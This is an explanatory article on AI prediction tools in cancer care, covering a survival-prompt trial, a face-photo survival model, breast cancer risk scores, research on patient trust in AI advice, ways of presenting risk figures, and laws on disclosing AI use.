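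Clinicians had these conversations at 15.2% of high-risk patients' visits with the prompts, compared with 3.6% without them. The trial tested the model together with reminders and a comparison with colleagues, so those may have mattered more than the model. A list the clinicians drew up themselves might also have worked.

The clinics counted a patient as high-risk if the predicted chance of death within six months was at least 10%. If the model was well calibrated, 90 of every 100 patients at that threshold would live more than six months. A 10% threshold would be far too low for stopping chemotherapy, but it is reasonable for starting a conversation, which does little harm if the patient lives for years.

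The researchers' follow-up, published in 2023, covered 20,506 patients. Conversations remained more common among high-risk patients, at 13.5% compared with 3.4%. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or another systemic cancer treatment in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Hospice enrolment, intensive care at the end of life and deaths in hospital did not change significantly.

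Treatment that late seldom helps and often makes a patient's last days worse, so the fall is probably an improvement. But these figures include only patients who died, and a patient who died because they stopped treatment too early would also count as someone spared futile chemotherapy. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare survival among all the high-risk patients. This risk is smaller than in the intensive care example because the prediction prompts a conversation, and the patient can still choose treatment.

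### Predicting survival from a photograph

In October 2026, researchers at Mass General Brigham published a model in *The Lancet Digital Health* that predicts cancer patients' survival from a single photograph of the face. The Straits Times' *AI tool predicts cancer survival chances with single face photo, study finds* reports that they trained it on more than 40 million face images and photographs of more than 30,000 cancer patients. In a test on 3,820 patients, 64 of the 122 with the highest scores died within 90 days. KSL's *How a photo of a person's face could help* reports that about 2% of the 975 patients with the lowest scores died in that time.

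The model clearly separates groups of patients, but 58 of the 122 with the highest scores were still alive after 90 days. A doctor who withheld treatment from all 122 because of their scores could shorten some of their lives, which would make the model look more accurate. Raymond Mak, one of the researchers, thinks the tool is unlikely to be used to deny patients treatment, and points out that doctors tend to overtreat at the end of life. IBTimes UK's *Could Your Face Reveal Your Cancer Survival Odds?* warns that patients who look old might get too little treatment, while frail patients who look young might get treatment they can't tolerate.

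Miroslaw Bober, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey who was not involved in the study, told reporters that the tool is not ready for clinics. IBTimes UK's *Your Selfie Could Soon Sit in Your Medical Record* summarises his main objections. The scores rank patients, but nobody has validated them as individual probabilities of survival. The study also didn't measure doctors' own assessments of patients' general health and fitness, so it can't show that the photograph adds anything to them. Oncologists already judge how frail a patient looks. If the model detects the same frailty, an oncologist who lowers the patient's survival estimate again because of the score is counting that frailty twice.

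The same group had compared an earlier tool, which estimates age from a face, with human judgement. Technology Networks' *AI Estimates of Biological Age From Face Photos Predicts Cancer Outcomes* describes how ten clinicians and researchers used photographs to predict which of 100 patients having palliative radiotherapy would die soon. They did only slightly better than chance, even when they knew facts such as the patient's age, and they improved significantly when they also saw the tool's estimate. But they never met the patients. Bober wants researchers to test the new model against doctors' judgement, and in different hospitals and patient groups. For a fair test, those doctors would need to examine the patients and record their own forecasts before seeing the score.

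## How do patients weigh an algorithm's percentage?

A patient may see an AI's prediction before any doctor has explained it. Suppose a 50-year-old woman has a routine mammogram. The radiologist finds nothing suspicious, and Clairity Breast gives her a 3% probability of developing breast cancer within five years. Her doctor might tell her the figure at an appointment, or she might see it first on her hospital's patient portal.

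The makers of these tools write their reports for doctors. According to the FDA, the label of ArteraAI Breast reserves the patient report for trained physicians. But since 2021, US federal rules have required hospitals to release most test results without delay, so a patient could open such a report before her oncologist does. In a survey of 8,139 people who had read test results on a portal, 96% wanted results immediately, even if no doctor had seen them yet (Steitz et al., 2023). Reading results before hearing from a doctor made 5% of people with normal results more worried, and 16.5% of those with abnormal ones.

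The woman can also ask a chatbot what her 3% means. According to OpenAI, hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week.

### Do patients trust AI less than doctors?

The best-known evidence that patients are reluctant to use medical AI comes from *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019). In a series of experiments, people were less willing to use health care from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it, mainly because they believed AI neglects what is unique about each person. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

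Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined three of these experiments, in which people rated their preference from 1 (the human) to 7 (the AI). In all six comparisons where the AI was more accurate than the human, the average rating was between 4.6 and 6.0, above the neutral point of 4. People therefore preferred the AI, though less strongly than they preferred a better human to a worse one. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had meant that people resist AI when all else is equal, and that this resistance is one consideration among several. Both sides agree that the data show people value a provider less for being an AI, but that enough extra accuracy makes up for this.

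People can trust medical advice less just because it is labelled as written by an AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same written answers to medical questions and varied only the stated author. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought an AI had written it, and in the second of the two studies they were also less willing to follow it. These effects were small. A random person who saw the "human" label would rate the advice as more reliable than a random person who saw the "AI" label about 58% of the time. The label made little difference to people's interest in trying the service.

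Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, seem to have found the opposite. They took patients' questions and doctors' answers from an online forum, and had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answer the same questions. Participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. In a second experiment, participants weren't told the source. They judged the AI's "low accuracy" answers valid in 87% of ratings, compared with 81% for the doctors' answers.

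The label "low accuracy" is a little misleading. Four physicians rated each AI answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate, and an answer could be classed as low accuracy with three ratings of "maybe accurate" and one of "accurate". Some of these answers may have been vague rather than wrong. The doctors' answers were also at a disadvantage, because some contained typing errors and participants found them harder to understand. Even so, participants did not notice a difference in quality that physicians saw.

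These results are consistent if we separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. Reis and colleagues kept the text the same, so only the label could affect the ratings. The second experiment by Shekar and colleagues had no labels, so people judged only the text, and the AI wrote more clearly. In their third experiment, labels had little effect on most ratings, but people trusted the AI's accurate answers more if they thought a doctor had written them. A patient may therefore trust her 3% slightly too little if she knows that an AI produced it, or too much if it comes with a fluent explanation whose source she doesn't know, without learning in either case whether the number is right.

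### What else changes patients' trust?

How well advice matches common sense can matter as much as who gives it. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, told 1,502 US adults that advice came from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse's advice more credible. They also preferred intuitive advice to counterintuitive advice, by a similar or larger margin, although both were medically accurate. This preference was stronger when the stakes were high. For a patient with chest discomfort, for example, people found advice to go to the emergency room more credible than advice to treat acid reflux, even though a heart attack was unlikely.

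Percentages can be counterintuitive too. A woman whose mother and aunt had breast cancer may not believe an estimate of 1% risk, whatever its source. She may be right to doubt one from Clairity's software, because it analyses only the mammogram and not her family history.

Landrum and colleagues also found that people more sceptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. Some patients may therefore trust a percentage more because no doctor produced it.

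The comparison also matters. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that an AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Respondents chose between paired visits whose features varied at random.

| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
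|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| AI trained on data that represent the US population, instead of no information | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | 11.1 |
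| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

Respondents cared a great deal about accuracy when told how accurate an AI was. Few real patients get this information, and a hospital's claim that its AI is "better than a specialist" would usually be hard to verify. Respondents were also no less likely to choose an AI trained mostly on data from wealthy white men than one whose training data they knew nothing about. They may have assumed the worst about the unknown data, or not have seen why training data mattered.

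### Does it help if the doctor looks first?

Longoni and colleagues found no resistance when AI only supported a human, but Reis and colleagues found that advice from "human + AI" fared no better than advice from AI alone. A newer study, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), suggests that patients care how the doctor uses the AI. Two groups of about 500 people in Germany imagined visits to an eye doctor. The first group trusted the decision less when the AI had suggested a diagnosis (5.00 on a seven-point scale) than when it had only highlighted features of the image (5.37). In the second group, this gap appeared when the doctor looked at the image and the AI's output together, but not when she had assessed the image herself first.

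Participants' stated willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly in either study. A small loss of trust may therefore have little effect on what patients do, although people imagining a visit may not know how they would act in a real one.

Clairity's intended use already follows this order, since the radiologist finishes reading the mammogram before anyone considers the prediction. A doctor can truthfully tell the woman this, which may reassure her. But it would be wrong to tell her that this order makes the decision more accurate, because in the experiment with veterinary radiologists, those who answered first were no more accurate overall than those who saw the AI's output from the start.

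Patients sometimes compare a doctor's opinion with an AI's. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) reports that people whose AI agreed with their doctor tended to trust the doctor more, and often treated the agreement as independent confirmation. When the two disagreed, people rarely sided with the AI, and most asked for an explanation or saw another doctor. Asking for an explanation is sensible, but agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems if the patient has told the chatbot what her doctor thinks, because that may influence its answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors' answers seem to have influenced GPT-4's.

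*Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (2025) reports a survey in which people with a previous abnormal mammogram were much more likely to want further examination when the AI and the radiologist disagreed. This was true whichever of them had raised the concern.

### Can patients get good advice from a chatbot?

Patients may not get the right answer from a language model even when the model can produce it. Bean and colleagues (2026, *Nature Medicine*) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others used whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

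When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right action in 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45%, which was no better than people who didn't use the models.

In the transcripts, people often left out important details, and the models sometimes misinterpreted what they wrote or gave inconsistent answers. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, people didn't always include it in their final answer. Doctors in the trials described earlier also left out good recommendations from language models, but doctors at least know which facts about a patient are likely to matter.

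These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The participants also worked from a script instead of their own symptoms. Still, the study shows why a model's exam results are a poor guide to how well it will advise the public. The woman with the 3% might ask a chatbot whether she should worry and not think to mention her mother's cancer. The chatbot could then explain the percentage correctly but would leave out the fact most likely to change it.

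### Which formats help people understand a risk?

Most research on this question used ordinary risk calculators or made-up figures, not AI. The arithmetic is the same whatever produced the number, so the findings on how well patients understand a percentage probably apply to AI as well. It is less certain that the findings on whether patients believe it also apply, because an AI label can change how much people trust a figure.

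A common recommendation is to use natural frequencies, which are counts of people, such as "of 1,000 women tested, 235 get a flag and 45 of those are ill". In a Cochrane review of 35 studies, Akl and colleagues (2011) found that patients and health professionals understood the results of diagnostic and screening tests better in this form than as probabilities. The advantage is greatest when people would otherwise have to combine several percentages, and is less clear for a single risk. When Woloshin and Schwartz (2011) showed nearly 3,000 US adults a drug's benefits and harms in different formats, participants understood plain percentages slightly better than natural frequencies.

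An icon array shows the same count as a picture. For a 3% risk, it has 100 small figures with 3 coloured, which makes the other 97 hard to overlook. Fagerlin and colleagues (2005) found that such pictures also made people less likely to be swayed by stories about individual patients when choosing a treatment.

Relative risks are more likely to mislead. Suppose the average five-year risk for women of the same age is 1.5%. The woman's doctor could tell her that her risk is twice the average, or that 15 more women in every 1,000 like her will develop cancer. Both are true, but "twice the average" sounds more alarming, and she can't tell from it whether her risk is 3% or 60%. Akl and colleagues found that a treatment's benefit seemed larger and was more persuasive when people read the relative reduction in risk instead of the absolute one.

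A 1995 British warning that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots showed how much harm this can do. The absolute risk rose from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000, but many women stopped taking the pill. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007) link the scare to an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

Decimals don't seem to help patients. Witteman and colleagues (2011) asked more than 3,400 US adults to imagine that an online calculator had estimated their risk of kidney cancer. Participants found the estimate more believable, and remembered it better, when it was a whole number. In the experiments where people preferred advisers who gave precise figures, they were judging how much another person knew. Witteman's participants were judging a computer's forecast of their own future, which they may have doubted anyone could know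 to a decimal place.

Words such as "high" need the same care as numbers. For *Acceptability of breast cancer risk assessment amongst general population women*, Horton, Hindmarch and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 British women in their thirties who had received a risk estimate from a conventional model, not an AI. The researchers called a ten-year risk of 3% or more "increased" because women consulted beforehand had thought "high" too alarming for a first letter. Interviewees in that category had an average risk of 4.1%. About 96 in 100 women with that risk would not develop breast cancer within ten years, so "increased" is a fair description. Some interviewees still found the technical language in their results confusing.

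### Should patients see an interval?

An honest estimate should include its uncertainty, but this can make people more anxious. Han and colleagues (2011) gave 240 adults aged 40 or over a hypothetical estimate of their own risk of colorectal cancer, either as a single figure or as a range. The range made people more worried about cancer, especially those who were not optimistic by nature. The range caused less worry when shown as a picture than as text, but this difference disappeared in a second experiment that gave fuller explanations.

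This is not a good reason to hide the uncertainty, because a little more worry may be the right response if a risk could be well above the single figure. In surveys of the public by van der Bles and colleagues, a numerical range barely reduced people's trust in a figure, while a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more. Those surveys concerned facts such as unemployment rates, so people may react differently to a range for their own risk of cancer.

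Most women in Horton's study received no margin of error. The exception was women at increased risk who were not white British. An oncologist told them that their estimate was less accurate, because the genetic part of the model works less well for ethnic minorities, and that they would get an updated one the following year. A range alone would not have shown them why the estimate was uncertain or when it might change.

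### What do people do with the number?

Patients usually say they want to know their risk of disease. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (2026), 77% of respondents would want to hear about an AI's prediction of future disease and 10% would not. Women in the focus groups for *Acceptability of breast cancer risk assessment for women aged 30–49* (2026) also welcomed the idea of a risk assessment, partly because a high result could give them access to earlier screening.

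Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017) found that 85% to 90% of adults in Germany and Spain would not want to know about various bad future events. Many were things nobody could prevent, such as the date of a partner's death. A woman can respond to a high risk of breast cancer with extra scans or preventive drugs, but she might feel differently about a prediction of early death from a photograph of her face. A doctor should therefore ask whether a patient wants to know a prognosis before revealing it. This question comes too late if the patient portal has already displayed the prognosis.

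Horton and colleagues found no sign of significant anxiety among the women they interviewed, but only 22 of the 101 women they invited took part, and very anxious women may have stayed away. Those at increased risk had also spoken to an experienced oncologist, who could offer them yearly screening. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a woman would react if she found the same result on a portal late on a Friday and couldn't reach anyone until Monday.

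The opposite danger is false reassurance, which the FDA listed among the risks of Clairity Breast. A woman with a low result may skip her next mammogram. But most of the cancers may occur among women with low results, as with TumorSight Risk's low-risk category, because many more women get low results.

A percentage alone may change behaviour less than its supporters or critics expect. Hollands and colleagues (2016) reviewed 18 studies in which people learned their genetic risk of a disease, and found no significant effect on smoking, diet, exercise or attendance at screening. The studies used genetic tests, not AI predictions, but the results suggest that a hospital should offer something useful with the percentage, such as an appointment to discuss extra screening.

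### What a clinician should tell the patient

A doctor who wants to explain the woman's 3% properly should cover five points:

- **The group.** About 3 in 100 women with this prediction will develop breast cancer. They are women with no known breast cancer at the time of the mammogram. According to Innolitics, the evidence did not show that the software works for women with breast implants.
- **The period.** The figure covers the five years after the mammogram. This matters if she compares it with another estimate, because 3% in five years is a much higher risk than the 3% in ten years that Horton's researchers used as their cut-off.
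- **The uncertainty.** The software had an AUC of 0.70 in its main study, so it ranks women by risk only moderately well.
- **What could change it.** A strong family history or a harmful gene variant could mean that her risk is higher, and preventive drugs could lower it. Dense breast tissue is a different matter, because it is visible on the mammogram and the software may already have counted it.
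- **The source.** An AI calculated the figure from the image, and the radiologist read the mammogram separately.

Doctors can briefly explain what the number means and why they don't simply accept it. One might tell a patient, "Your mammogram looks normal. A computer program also used it to estimate your risk of breast cancer over the next five years. Of 100 women with a result like yours, about 3 will get it in that time and 97 won't. The estimate doesn't account for your mother's breast cancer, so I think your own risk is somewhat higher, and I'd like to talk about extra scans."

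### Should the law require doctors to disclose AI?

Since January 2025, California has required a notice on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Since January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care.

The main argument for such laws is that patients have a right to know how others reach decisions about their bodies. Schaffernak and colleagues cite several studies in which patients expected doctors to disclose AI and explain its part in the decision. Disclosure is also useful because a woman who knows that software produced her 3% can ask what it left out or whether anyone has tested it on women like her.

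The main argument against disclosure rules is that they can put patients off good care. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an experiment with 1,276 adults, people saw a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if they learned that the doctor used AI. Their willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16 when the AI helped with diagnosis, and to 3.32 when it only did administrative work. The drop for administrative work counts against a broad rule, because using software to book appointments has no bearing on the quality of a diagnosis. Patients who received notices about every such program could also learn to ignore them all, as most people ignore cookie banners.

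But a doctor who hides AI to keep a patient's trust is relying on the patient's ignorance, and may lose far more trust if the patient finds out later. Disclosure might also reduce trust less if it included evidence of the AI's accuracy and explained that a clinician was involved. People in Bracic's study responded strongly to both, and a bare notice mentions neither. If disclosure is voluntary, patients may avoid doctors who are honest about AI and choose others who use the same software without saying so. A law requiring every doctor to disclose would remove the advantage of keeping quiet.

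A sensible disclosure rule would depend on what the AI does. The case for disclosure is strong for Clairity's percentage, because the woman can't interpret it without knowing what information the software used and left out. The case is much weaker for a program that types up her doctor's notes, provided the doctor checks them.
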